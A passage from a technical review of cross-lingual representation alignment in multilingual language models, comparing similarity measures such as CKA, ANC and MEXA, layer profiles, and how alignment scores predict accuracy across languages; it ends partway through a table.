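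Del and Fishel's retrieval test favors some measures over others because it relies on cosines. But near-identical vectors fail it, and its results agree with other evidence that multilingual BERT transfers skills between languages. Del and Fishel recommended the plain mean with either CKA or SVCCA, a form of CCA that first reduces the vectors to their main components.

### Why CKA can fall to zero

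Their 2022 experiment cast doubt on the CKA part of that advice. One of the three encoders they trained, Normformer, had a CKA near zero in layers 6 to 12, even though it transferred well and translations were still often nearest neighbours in those layers.

Del and Fishel also applied PWCCA and SVCCA to the same layers and got values of about 0.5 to 0.8. This points to the way CKA weights its terms. The formula can be rewritten as

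CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

Here uᵢ describes how the English sentences vary along their i-th main direction, and λᵢ is how much they vary along it. vⱼ and μⱼ describe the other language in the same way. CCA uses the same (uᵢ · vⱼ)² terms without the λ and μ, so every direction counts equally. In CKA, the directions with the most variance dominate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the vectors have 501 uncorrelated coordinates. Of these, 500 have variance 1 and the same value for each translation as for its original. The last has variance 100, and its values in the two languages are unrelated. CKA is then 500 / (100² + 500), or about 0.05, while the plain average used in CCA is 500/501. Most translations would still be nearest neighbours, because the 500 shared coordinates together contribute more to the cosine than the unrelated one. A pattern like this would reproduce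 Del and Fishel's findings, though they did not establish that it was the cause.

ANC avoids this failure because a correlation does not depend on a coordinate's variance. In the example, the odd coordinate is one of 501 in the average, so ANC is close to 1. In the real Normformer, ANC rose and then declined slightly, as it did in the other two encoders.

ANC assumes that each coordinate does the same job in English and in French. Del and Fishel give two reasons to expect this within one model. When a model learns a task from English examples, its final step attaches a weight to each coordinate, and those weights can work for French only if the coordinates behave similarly in both languages. Each layer also adds its output to its input, which helps a coordinate keep its role from layer to layer. Because of this assumption, ANC will underrate the similarity of two languages whose vectors have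 the same arrangement but a different orientation.

### A comparison across 21 models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) ran the largest test of the measures so far in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They applied four measures to 21 decoders from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. To get a transfer score for each model, they trained it further on English examples of five tasks, then tested it on the same tasks in up to nine other languages.

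Every model was strongly anisotropic, with an average cosine similarity of more than 0.85 between random hidden states in its middle layers. Anisotropy did not make the models worse. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two families that transferred best, were among the most anisotropic.

The measures ranked the models very differently. Their rank correlations with the models' transfer scores, where 1 means the same order, were 0.14 for CKA, 0.84 for ANC, 0.90 for interlingual local overlap (ILO), and 0.52 for a measure that compresses the vectors before comparing them. ILO is calculated from the five nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens per language, and is higher when those neighbours come from many other languages.

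The fourth measure failed. It keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variance, which left two directions out of as many as 5,120 in the models it rated highest. A simple classifier could not tell the ten languages apart using those two directions, but it identified the language 96% to 99% of the time using the discarded ones. The measure also gave XGLM, a multilingual family, the same score of 0.03 as OPT, which Meta trained almost entirely on English, although XGLM transferred far better.

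CKA subtracts the average vector first, so its failure can't be due only to the direction that all the vectors share, which is the explanation Holmström and colleagues give. A more likely cause is that the remaining variance is concentrated in a few directions, which CKA weights most.

The study recommends ILO because it was the only measure that still tracked transfer in comparisons of models from the same family. But when the study ranked the nine languages within each model, the median correlation with transfer was 0.77 for ANC with English, 0.68 for ILO and 0.47 for CKA with English. So CKA carries some information about languages even though it is almost useless for ranking models, and ANC does at least as well as ILO on this simple comparison. All ten languages in the study have plenty of text online, so the results may not hold for low-resource ones. The study did not include MEXA.

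### Memorised verses and larger pools

The choice of sentences can distort a score even when the measure is sound. For example, the hidden state at the last token of a memorised Bible verse may reflect the words that come next. If a model has memorised a verse in English but not in Swahili, its hidden states for the two versions will differ even if it understands both.

Kargaran and colleagues' results fit this account. On FLORES, the average correlation between MEXA scores and task results was 0.93 with both the weighted mean and the last token. On the Bible, it was 0.88 with the weighted mean and 0.77 with the last token. Old spelling and loose translation affect both kinds of sentence vector, so they do not easily explain why the correlation was lower with the last token. The evidence for memorisation is indirect, however, because the count of repeated Bible verses comes from Dolma, the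 training corpus of OLMo, and the other eight models were trained on different data.

Retrieval also gets harder as the pool of sentences grows. For a given sentence pair, let q be the probability that a randomly chosen other pair contains a closer match for one of the given pair's sentences. The given pair succeeds in a pool of n pairs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected MEXA score is the average of this probability over all pairs.

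Going from 100 sentences to 997 raises the exponent from 99 to 996, about tenfold. A language that scores 0.90 on 100 sentences can therefore be expected to score anywhere from 0.35 to 0.90 on 997 similar ones, depending on how difficulty is distributed across the sentences. Suppose two languages both score 0.60 on 100 sentences. If 60% of the first language's sentences have no close rivals and the rest always fail, its score stays at 0.60. If every sentence in the second has the same small chance, about 0.5%, of losing to each added pair, its score falls below 0.01. Real languages lie between these extremes, and no fixed formula can convert a score on 100 sentences into a score on 997.

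Pool sizes in published studies range from 100 sentences for MEXA to 10,000 for Del and Fishel's tests. Researchers with a larger pool can make their scores comparable with those from a smaller one by repeatedly drawing subsets of the smaller size and averaging the results, provided both pools contain the same kind of text.

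## What alignment looks like from layer to layer and language to language

In most of the language models researchers have examined, similarity to English generally rises over the first layers, stays high through the middle layers and falls towards the output. Languages differ mainly in how high the similarity gets.

### "First align, then predict"

Researchers first saw part of this shape in a translation model. In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) studied a Google system that translated between English and 102 other languages. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence and used SVCCA to compare these averages across languages. When the system translated into English, the representations of the source languages became more similar towards the top of the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, but even there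 they were far from perfectly aligned.

That system was trained on more than 25 billion pairs of translated sentences, so its training rewarded similar vectors for sentences with the same English translation. Most language models learn from ordinary text that doesn't mark which sentences are translations of each other. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found similarity between languages in such models too. They trained eight-layer encoders on English and either French, Russian or Chinese. CKA between the two languages was highest in the first few layers and lower in the last ones, and higher for closely related languages.

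Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *First Align, then Predict*. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT to label parts of speech, parse grammar and find names, then measured CKA between English and Russian using the plain mean. For all three tasks, CKA rose to about 78% at layer 5 of 12 and then fell. They found the same rise and fall before fine-tuning and in the other languages they tested.

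Muller and colleagues tested what the layers contribute by replacing the weights of two neighbouring layers with random numbers before training the model on an English task. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered parsing scores by less than 1 point in English but by almost 16 points on average in other languages. Resetting the top two layers lowered the English score by 0.1 points and raised scores in the other languages by 1 point. Resetting the lower layers also reduced the CKA between English and Russian. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages' representations and the upper layers then do the task in much the same way for every language.

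Muller and colleagues used English from other sources to test whether the lower layers help with unfamiliar text of any kind, rather than with other languages in particular. Resetting the first two layers lowered performance by 0.9 points on English literature, compared with 5.8 points on French translations of the English test sentences.

These experiments covered one encoder with 12 layers. In a 2022 paper, Del and Fishel used ANC to measure larger models: four versions of XLM-R, with 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and five versions of the decoder XGLM, with 564 million to 7.5 billion. In all nine, similarity to English rose and then fell across the layers. The scores are averages over French, German, Russian and Estonian, which all have plenty of digital text, and Del and Fishel warn that the results may not hold for languages with very little. They didn't repeat the resetting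 experiment, so their results don't show what each part of the larger models does.

### Profiles of recent decoders

Kargaran and colleagues plotted the MEXA score at each layer of two Meta models for 20 combinations of language and script from different families. The models were Llama 1 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, which both have 32 layers. Scores were low in the first layers, where the vectors still mostly reflect the language of the text, and rose towards the middle. High-resource languages scored higher across the layers. Llama 3.1 scored well above Llama 1 for many languages, and low-resource languages had the most room to improve.

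The size of the improvement is clearer in their table of adjusted scores for 203 language labels. Dividing each score by the model's English accuracy gives the language's peak MEXA score to within about 0.01. Greek rises from 0.22 in Llama 1 to 0.99 in Llama 3.1, Swahili from 0.22 to 0.83, and Thai from 0.05 to 0.95. German reaches 1.00 in both models, while Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, stays near zero in both.

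Newer models are not always better aligned. Averaged over 116 languages, peak alignment was 0.36 in Llama 1 and 0.25 in Llama 2, and for German it fell from 1.00 to 0.73. Kargaran and colleagues do not explain the drop. Llama 2 scored slightly higher than Llama 1 on the tests, though, both in English and in the other languages.

Li and colleagues drew similar curves using average cosine similarity for ten languages in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. German, Spanish, French and Indonesian generally stayed above 0.6, while Igbo, Kazakh, Kannada, Oriya and Turkmen were often below 0.4. Chinese was slightly below the other high-resource languages in every model except Qwen, which was trained on much more Chinese text. In Qwen, Chinese was level with the others and rose in the last few layers. The order of the languages therefore depends partly on the training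 text.

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, found much higher cosines when they compared the plain means of the hidden states for MMLU questions in English, Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. In Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, similarity to English from layer 6 to layer 55 was close to 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95–0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. It dipped slightly after that. In BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, similarity was 0.97–0.99 in the middle layers, then fell from layer 24 to layer 30, to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi.

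Tamo and colleagues take the plateau as evidence of a shared space of meaning, but they did not compare it with the similarity of unrelated questions. Holmström and colleagues found strong anisotropy in the Qwen3 family, meaning that its vectors crowd into similar directions even for unrelated texts, so much of a score of 0.95 may not reflect shared meaning. The questions' shared format could raise the similarity further. Because the crowding affects all the languages, the differences between them are more informative than the height of the plateau.

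In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a newer kind of model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave school mathematics problems in 11 languages to three versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Each model had to reason in the language of the question. They cut the reasoning short at various points, asked for an answer, and tracked how the correct answer emerged across the layers.

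They found that the internal steps developed similarly in all the languages and broadly resembled those for English, most strongly for high-resource languages and for problems that the model solved. Accuracy varied much more between languages. In the largest model, accuracy averaged over all the cut-off points was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili.

The other study concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, compared Hebrew with English in two such models of about 30 billion parameters, one from Alibaba and one from Nvidia. They ran parallel text, including transcripts of TED talks, through both models and recorded which experts the router chose.

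To measure how evenly a language uses the experts in a layer, they calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of that language's tokens that go to expert i. With 128 experts, the entropy is 7 bits if all receive equal shares and 3 bits if the tokens are spread evenly over only eight. In the final layers, the entropy for Hebrew dropped sharply as its tokens crowded into a few experts. The drop was largely absent in English.

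Their results also support an earlier finding that the experts used for different languages are most similar in the middle layers and differ most in the first and last ones. The alignment profiles have the same shape, but two languages could use the same experts and still have quite different hidden states. Bar Joseph and colleagues found a similar crowding in Japanese and describe it as a feature of low-resource languages. Japanese is hardly low-resource, though, since it ranks ninth among the non-English languages in Meta's published figures for Llama 2. How little training text a language has relative to English may matter more than the absolute amount.

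### What each part of a profile indicates

The peak of a MEXA profile cannot be used to rank languages that reach the maximum score. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, French, Russian, Chinese and Galician all peak at 1.00 on 100 FLORES sentences. A high peak also does not imply a capable model. German peaks at 1.00 in Llama 1, which answered only 42% of the English Belebele questions correctly. When alignment is measured by average cosine instead, the height of the peak also has to be compared with a baseline.

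**Onset.** The layer where a profile starts to climb suggests how much processing the model needs before its vectors reflect meaning more than spelling. This is plausible because the first vector for a token depends only on the token itself, and languages with different scripts share few tokens. A tokeniser that splits a language into small pieces might delay the climb, but we can't establish that by observing finished models. The layer also depends on the measure, because crowded vectors can give high raw cosines before the MEXA score rises. Li and colleagues found that the early layers of Llama 2 fluctuated more in the 13-billion-parameter version than in the 7-billion-parameter version, which makes a precise onset hard to identify.

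A profile's width is the share of layers in which alignment is high, and the ratio of the mean over layers to the maximum is a rough measure of it. If a language scored the same in a fraction w of the layers and zero in the rest, the ratio would be w. In the averages that Kargaran and colleagues report for 116 languages on FLORES, the ratio is 0.61 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.54 for Llama 1, 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.21 for OLMo 1.7. The Llama 2 and OLMo profiles are therefore narrow as well as low.

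Similarity alone cannot show that a wide plateau means the model does more of its work on a representation that the languages share, nor can it establish Tamo and colleagues' claim that the middle layers "perform task reasoning". Each layer adds its output to its input, so vectors that are similar at layer 10 will tend to remain similar at layer 20 even if the layers between do little. To learn whether the model uses the shared part, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the output changes.

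The best-supported explanation for the drop in alignment in the final layers is that the model has to produce words in a particular language. A decoder reading Arabic must usually predict an Arabic word next, while one reading the same sentence in English must usually predict an English word. Results from the translation system fit this account. Its encoder did not have to produce words in the source language, and similarity between the source languages rose all the way to the top layer.

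Tamo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a few layers at the end are enough to control the language of the answer. Qwen3 often answered in English when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language. On MMLU, only 8% of its answers to such prompts were in the language of the question. Training just its last two layers raised this to above 99%. For BLOOM, training the last layer alone raised it from 29% to 99%. They also report that the similarity in the middle layers was the same after this training, which was certain in advance because they had frozen all the earlier layers.

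The size of the final drop does not show how well a model handles a language. When both the instructions and the question were in the target language, BLOOM, which has a steep drop, answered MMLU questions in the right language 68% of the time, compared with 45% for Qwen3. But BLOOM got 16% of the answers right, while Qwen3 got 52%. These are only two models, and they differ in size and training as well as in alignment profile.

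### Data, kinship and script

Languages with high alignment profiles tend to have more training text, use the Latin alphabet and be related to English. Llama 2 offers the best chance of separating these factors because Meta published language shares for its training text. Li and colleagues found that the average cosine was highest for German (0.17% of the text), lower for Chinese (0.13%) and lowest for Kannada (at most 0.01%), and concluded that a larger share leads to greater similarity.

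The table below adds more languages and the same model's peak MEXA scores, again with English accuracy divided out. "Not listed" means a language is not among the 27 that Meta named.

| Language | Share of training text | Script | Average cosine | Peak MEXA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.17% | Latin | 0.723 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | Latin | 0.768 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 0.13% | Cyrillic | 0.734 | 0.71 |
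| Chinese | 0.13% | Chinese | 0.552 | 0.66 |
| Polish | 0.09% | Latin | 0.664 | 0.46 |
| Malay | Not listed | Latin | 0.651 | 0.35 |
| Welsh | Not listed | Latin | 0.396 | 0.23 |
| Tamil | Not listed | Tamil | 0.347 | 0.04 |
| Urdu | Not listed | Arabic | 0.275 | 0.04 |

The two scores come from different calculations and different texts. Li and colleagues used a separate set of sentences for each language, which may affect their ranking. Each MEXA score is uncertain by about 0.05.

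**Training data.** Languages with at least 0.13% of the text score well above Welsh, Tamil and Urdu on both measures, so having a measurable share clearly matters. Among the listed languages, the exact share explains much less. Spanish, Russian and Chinese have the same share, yet their average cosines range from 0.552 to 0.768. German has the largest share but is not the most similar to English. Portuguese and Polish both have 0.09%, but their MEXA peaks are 0.85 and 0.46.

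Some of the apparent penalty for Chinese comes from the choice of measure. The average cosine for Chinese is 0.18 below that for Russian, but its MEXA peak is only about 0.05 lower, a difference within the margin of error. Chinese vectors may be further from English vectors in general but still match those of their translations nearly as well as Russian vectors do.

The MEXA scores suggest that a language benefits from having relatives that are well represented in the training text. Catalan makes up 0.04% of the text, less than a third of Spanish's share, but peaks at 0.81. Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, has no listed share and peaks at 0.64. Greek, Hebrew, Thai and Turkish also have no listed share, and they peak at only 0.04 to 0.08, although all four are among the 36 or so most common languages on the web and Galician is not. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet,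 so a shared alphabet is not enough by itself for a high score.

Meta's figures may understate how much Galician the model saw. An automatic tool identified the languages, and it might have mislabeled some Galician as Portuguese or left it in the 8% of text it could not identify. The same may apply to Malay, which is very close to Indonesian, which Meta lists at 0.03%.

Being related to English does not seem to be enough for a language to align closely with it. Western Frisian is one of the closest living relatives of English and uses the same alphabet, but it has little text online and is not on Meta's list. Its average cosine in Llama 2 is 0.378, barely above the 0.347 of Tamil, which is unrelated to English and has its own script.

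The translation system that Kudugunta and colleagues studied also grouped languages by family, with Slavic, Germanic, Romance and Turkic clusters. Within the Turkic cluster, Turkish and Azerbaijani lay apart from Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Kazakh. At the bottom of the encoder, languages written in Cyrillic partly separated from those written in Latin letters. Further up, script mattered less and family more. Serbian, which the training data had in Cyrillic, and Croatian, in Latin letters, were each other's nearest neighbours from the start and practically coincided at the top. Kudugunta and colleagues caution that other factors could produce such groups. For example, countries that share a script may also share political ties, and so have similar material on the web.

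**Script.** A cleaner test is to compare one language with itself in two scripts, which holds kinship constant. FLORES has several such cases. These are the peak MEXA scores in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Language | In Arabic script | In Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Minangkabau | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Banjar | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Acehnese | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Script makes a very large difference, but neither Arabic nor Latin script is better for every language. Arabic does far better in its own script, as it did in Llama 1, where it peaked at 0.41 in Arabic script and 0.12 in Latin script. Minangkabau, Banjar and Acehnese, three languages of Indonesia now written mostly in Latin letters, do better in Latin script. The most likely explanation is that each language does best in the script in which the model has seen most of it. For the three Indonesian languages,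 Latin letters also make it possible to recognise words they share with Indonesian or Malay. The scores cannot separate these two effects.

Kashmiri's alignment score peaks at 0.23 in both Arabic script and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The model probably saw little Kashmiri in either script. Kargaran and colleagues observe that among languages with very little text, those in Latin script tend to score higher. They suggest that the tokeniser handles Latin letters better, which is reasonable, but these comparisons don't test it.

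The data suggest that a language needs text in its own script, or a close relative with plenty of text in that script, before it can match English well. Kinship with English and use of the Latin alphabet matter less, and mostly because they go along with these advantages. This evidence comes largely from two Llama models, and published data shares exist for only one of them.

### Languages that stay apart

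Kargaran and colleagues also mapped the sentence vectors of their 20 languages in Llama 3.1 at the input, layer 13 and layer 32. They used t-SNE, which places points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Sentences grouped by language at the input and at layer 32. At layer 13, the sentences of most languages mixed, and only some languages with very little training text, those with the lowest MEXA scores, remained in their own clusters. Distances between clusters on a t-SNE map are not reliable, so the map does not show how far apart these languages are.

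A language's sentences might form a separate cluster because the model distinguishes them well but keeps them in a different region, or because it gives them all similar vectors. Li and colleagues found signs of the second explanation. On a two-dimensional plot of Gemma's vectors, the sentences of high-resource languages spread widely, whereas those of low-resource languages fell nearly on a straight line. The researchers measured this by how unequally a language's vectors varied across their main directions, with 0 meaning equally. In the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, the score was 0.04 for Italian and 0.09 for French, compared with 0.75 for Nepali and 0.85 for Kazakh.

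If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, many sentences will have similar vectors and be hard to match to their translations. How evenly a language's vectors are spread does not closely track their similarity to English, however. Burmese had a more even spread than Kazakh, at 0.36, but a lower average cosine with English, 0.30 compared with 0.38.

### Aligned languages remain distinguishable

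Even where languages are well aligned, their vectors differ. Kim and Lee (2026) found that the input's language can be identified from a model's hidden states at every layer. Holmström and colleagues' results with a language classifier also suggest this.

High scores leave plenty of room for such information. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c differ by a vector of length

√(2 − 2c)

When two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.97, the difference between them is about 24% of that length, and at 0.99 it is about 14%. If some of that difference points in the same direction for every Arabic sentence, a classifier can learn to recognise Arabic from it.

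The difference can be even larger with a MEXA score of 1. Suppose a model adds the same vector to every Arabic sentence vector, and this added vector is at right angles to all the English and original Arabic sentence vectors. The dot products between Arabic and English sentences do not change, but the Arabic vectors become longer, so all the cosines shrink. If the Arabic vectors started with equal lengths, the cosines all shrink by the same proportion. The highest number in every row and column then stays in the same place, and the MEXA score does not change, however long the added vector is.

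Tamo and colleagues applied the logit lens to BLOOM. This method treats a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's and reads off the word the model would produce. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, the words in the first ten layers were mostly in the language of the question, with probabilities from 0.4 to 1. That language was less dominant in the middle layers and became more dominant again after layer 20. Yet the average cosine similarity with English rose rapidly over the early layers and was 0.97–0.99 in the middle. In Qwen3, by contrast, the words were mostly English until about layer 55, whatever the language of the question.

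The model needs some record of which language it is reading to reply in that language, so perfect overlap with English at every layer would be a fault. Low alignment is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the model has not connected a language's sentences with their meanings, or that it has done so in a part of the space that comparison with English does not measure.

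## How well alignment predicts a model's performance in a language

To test whether an alignment score reflects ability, researchers measure one model's alignment score and accuracy in many languages and correlate the two. Most report the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when accuracy plotted against alignment falls exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, so a correlation of 0.90 accounts for 81% of it.

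### The MEXA correlations

Kargaran and colleagues used three multiple-choice tests. From Belebele, they used 116 language labels other than English. The other two tests, m-MMLU and m-ARC, are machine translations of MMLU and ARC in 33 and 31 languages, mostly produced by GPT-3.5. Each prompt included five worked examples before the question, and the option to which the model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer. The default MEXA score uses the position-weighted mean for each sentence, then averages over all layers. The table gives the correlations averaged over the nine models.

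| Test | FLORES, mean over layers | FLORES, maximum | Bible, mean over layers | Bible, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| m-MMLU | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| m-ARC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

With the default settings, the average correlation is 0.93 for FLORES and 0.88 for the Bible, which together give the headline figure of 0.90. Individual models vary more. The correlation between default FLORES scores and Belebele is 0.83 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.97 for Mistral 7B.

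Kargaran and colleagues attribute the difference between the mean and the maximum to the difficulty of the test. Belebele is fairly easy, so even low-resource languages get reasonable results. The mean puts many of these languages near 0, which is too low. On m-ARC, even languages with a moderate amount of text do poorly, and the maximum rates the weak ones too high. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Anyone forecasting performance on a new test would have to guess its difficulty first.

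The average cosine similarity predicts accuracy less well than MEXA. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1, its correlation with accuracy on Belebele is 0.77, compared with 0.93 for MEXA. The average cosine therefore accounts for 59% of the variation in accuracy, and MEXA for 86%. For Llama 1, the correlations are 0.65 for the average cosine and 0.84 for MEXA.

Even a high correlation can leave large errors for single languages. When a straight line predicts accuracy, the typical error is

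s × √(1 − r²)

where s is the standard deviation of accuracy across languages. With r = 0.90 the error is 44% of s. If accuracies vary by 15 percentage points, the typical error is 6.5 points, and about one language in twenty will be off by more than 13. That is good enough to separate languages a model can read from languages it can't. It is too coarse to choose between two languages whose true accuracies differ by 5 points.

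### From a score to an expected accuracy

A MEXA score of 0.65 does not mean 65% correct answers. To turn one into the other, Kargaran and colleagues apply a straight line to the adjusted score, which is the MEXA score multiplied by the model's accuracy in English:

expected accuracy = 1/4 + 3/4 × (MEXA × English accuracy)

They call this the ideal line. The intercept is 1/4 because all three tests have four options, so a model that understands nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. The slope is 3/4 so that an adjusted score of 1 gives an accuracy of 1.

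Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has an English accuracy of 0.877 on Belebele, and its maximum MEXA score on FLORES averages 0.654 over the 116 languages. These give an expected accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.877 × 0.654 = 0.68. The measured average was 0.57, 11 points lower.

The line also has a flaw that is visible without any data. If a language were perfectly aligned, with a MEXA score of 1, the model should do as well in it as in English. For Llama 3.1 the ideal line instead gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.877 = 0.91, which is above the English accuracy of 0.88. Guessing raises the English accuracy too, so adding a quarter counts it twice. A consistent version would run from 1/4 at a MEXA score of 0 to the English accuracy at a score of 1:

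expected accuracy = 1/4 + MEXA × (English accuracy − 1/4)

The table applies both lines to the published averages for Belebele. The MEXA column is the maximum over layers on FLORES, averaged over the languages.

| Model | English accuracy | MEXA | Ideal line | Consistent line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 0.77 | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 0.72 | 75% | 73% | 71% |
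| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 0.65 | 68% | 66% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 0.65 | 67% | 65% | 55% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 85% | 0.59 | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 84% | 0.47 | 55% | 53% | 45% |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 77% | 0.20 | 36% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 0.25 | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 1 7B | 42% | 0.36 | 36% | 31% | 28% |

The ideal line is too high for all nine models, though only by a tenth of a point for OLMo, and the line's average error is 6.4 points. The consistent line has an average error of 4.4 points but is still about 10 points too high for Llama 3. A likely reason for the overestimates is that matching translations is easier than reading comprehension. To find a sentence's translation among 100 sentences on different subjects, a model's vectors need only capture the gist, while a Belebele question may depend on one detail.

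Without the adjustment for English accuracy, Llama 2 would rank above OLMo. With it, both lines put the two models in the right order.

When test results are available, Kargaran and colleagues fit the line to them. For Llama 3.1 8B they fitted four lines, one for each pairing of FLORES or the Bible with Belebele or m-ARC. The slopes range from 0.57 to 0.68, all below the ideal 0.75. The line with slope 0.573 and intercept 0.242 gives exactly the measured Belebele average of 0.57 because a least-squares line always passes through the averages of its data, so the match is not evidence for the method. Fitting also requires test results in both high-resource and low-resource languages, which the score was meant to make unnecessary.

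The way of combining layers affects the ranking of models more than the ranking of languages. Gemma 2 9B has a higher mean over layers than Llama 3.1 70B but a lower maximum. Llama 3.1 70B did better on all three tests in languages other than English: 77% to 71% on Belebele, 64% to 56% on m-MMLU and 51% to 48% on m-ARC, although it answered only the first 500 questions of m-MMLU. After adjusting for English accuracy, the mean still puts Gemma 2 ahead by 0.47 to 0.39. It also puts OLMo last of the nine models, below Llama 1 and Llama 2, both of which OLMo beats on Belebele. The maximum and English accuracy together rank the nine models in the same order as Belebele, except for two swaps between neighbours. So the default setting, which uses the mean, is a poor choice for comparing models, though Kargaran and colleagues chose it because it gave the best correlations across languages.

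### Twenty-seven variants on newer models

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the exercise on three models from 2025, Qwen3 (14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Ministral 3 (14 billion). They tested a base version of each, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. They computed 27 alignment scores for each of 44 languages, using 997 FLORES sentences for every score except DALI, which uses Belebele's own questions and answers.

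In one of their tests, SIB-200, a model assigns a short text to one of seven topics, such as travel or politics. The instructions and topic names were in English regardless of the text's language. They ran the other test, Belebele, entirely in the language under test. The prompt included three solved questions, and the model then had to write out the correct option.

The best of the 27 variants had these correlations with accuracy:

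| Model | Topic classification | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3, base | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Ministral 3, base | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Ministral 3, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because the best variant changes from row to row. On topic classification, retrieval with the English one-word-summary prompt worked best for both versions of Qwen3 and for the base Ministral 3. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that this vector does well because the task has English instructions. On reading comprehension, the position-weighted mean worked best for three models and ANC for four. Someone estimating ability in languages without tests could not choose the variant from the results.

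The correlation for a variant fixed in advance is a fairer figure. Al Ali and colleagues recommend the position-weighted mean with ANC, because each performed best in more settings than the alternatives. They recommend simple retrieval when a researcher needs a score for each sentence. For the three base models, the recommended variants compare with the best ones as follows.

| Test and model | Best variant | Weighted mean with ANC | Weighted mean with retrieval |
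|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, Qwen3 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Topics, Gemma 3 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Topics, Ministral 3 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Reading, Qwen3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Reading, Gemma 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Reading, Ministral 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The recommended ANC variant predicts reading comprehension almost as well as the best variant. It does much worse on topic classification, where for Qwen3 it accounts for only 29% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 67% for the best variant. Retrieval averages 0.80 over the six rows, slightly better than ANC's 0.77. The case for ANC rests on counting wins, which ignores the size of each win or loss, and partly on the translation experiments in the same paper, where ANC won most often.

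The differences between variants are also uncertain. For 44 independent languages, a measured correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.82. All the variants use the same languages, so the gaps between them are less noisy than that range implies, but a lead of 0.03 is still weak evidence that one variant is better. Some of the 27 variants are also nearly equivalent, since the three forms of retrieval (no margin, a difference margin and a ratio margin) almost always agree to within 0.01.

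Some variants predict performance well in one model and poorly in another. DALI's correlation with Belebele accuracy is 0.90 in the base Ministral 3, 0.24 in the base Qwen3 and 0.13 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3, even though it uses Belebele's own questions. The one variant that needs no hidden states uses Eflomal, a program that matches words between translations. It runs on the tokeniser's output and gives a higher score when the two languages' tokens are easier to match. Its correlations in the base models range from 0.17 to 0.50 on topic classification and from 0.24 to 0.53 on reading comprehension. Al Ali and colleagues recommend it only when a model's weights are unavailable, and even then it gives a very rough estimate.

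### Neurons in place of hidden states

*From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes NeuronXA, which replaces the hidden states with values from inside each layer's feed-forward step to get a better vector to compare. That step expands a token's vector into a much longer list of intermediate values, called neurons, before shrinking it again. (Del and Fishel use the same word for the coordinates of the hidden state.) By default, each neuron counts as 1 if its value for a token is above zero and as 0 otherwise, and the sentence vector is the position-weighted mean of these ones and zeros. The rest of the method follows MEXA in its default form.

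The motive is anisotropy. Recording only whether a neuron is on or off stops a few very large values from dominating the cosines.

Huang and colleagues tested nine models with 100 FLORES sentences per language. They report an average correlation of 0.9556 between alignment and accuracy on Belebele, m-MMLU and m-ARC. Based on averages over the same three tests, their measure's advantage over MEXA depends almost entirely on the sentence vector.

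| Sentence vector | MEXA | NeuronXA |
|---|---|---|
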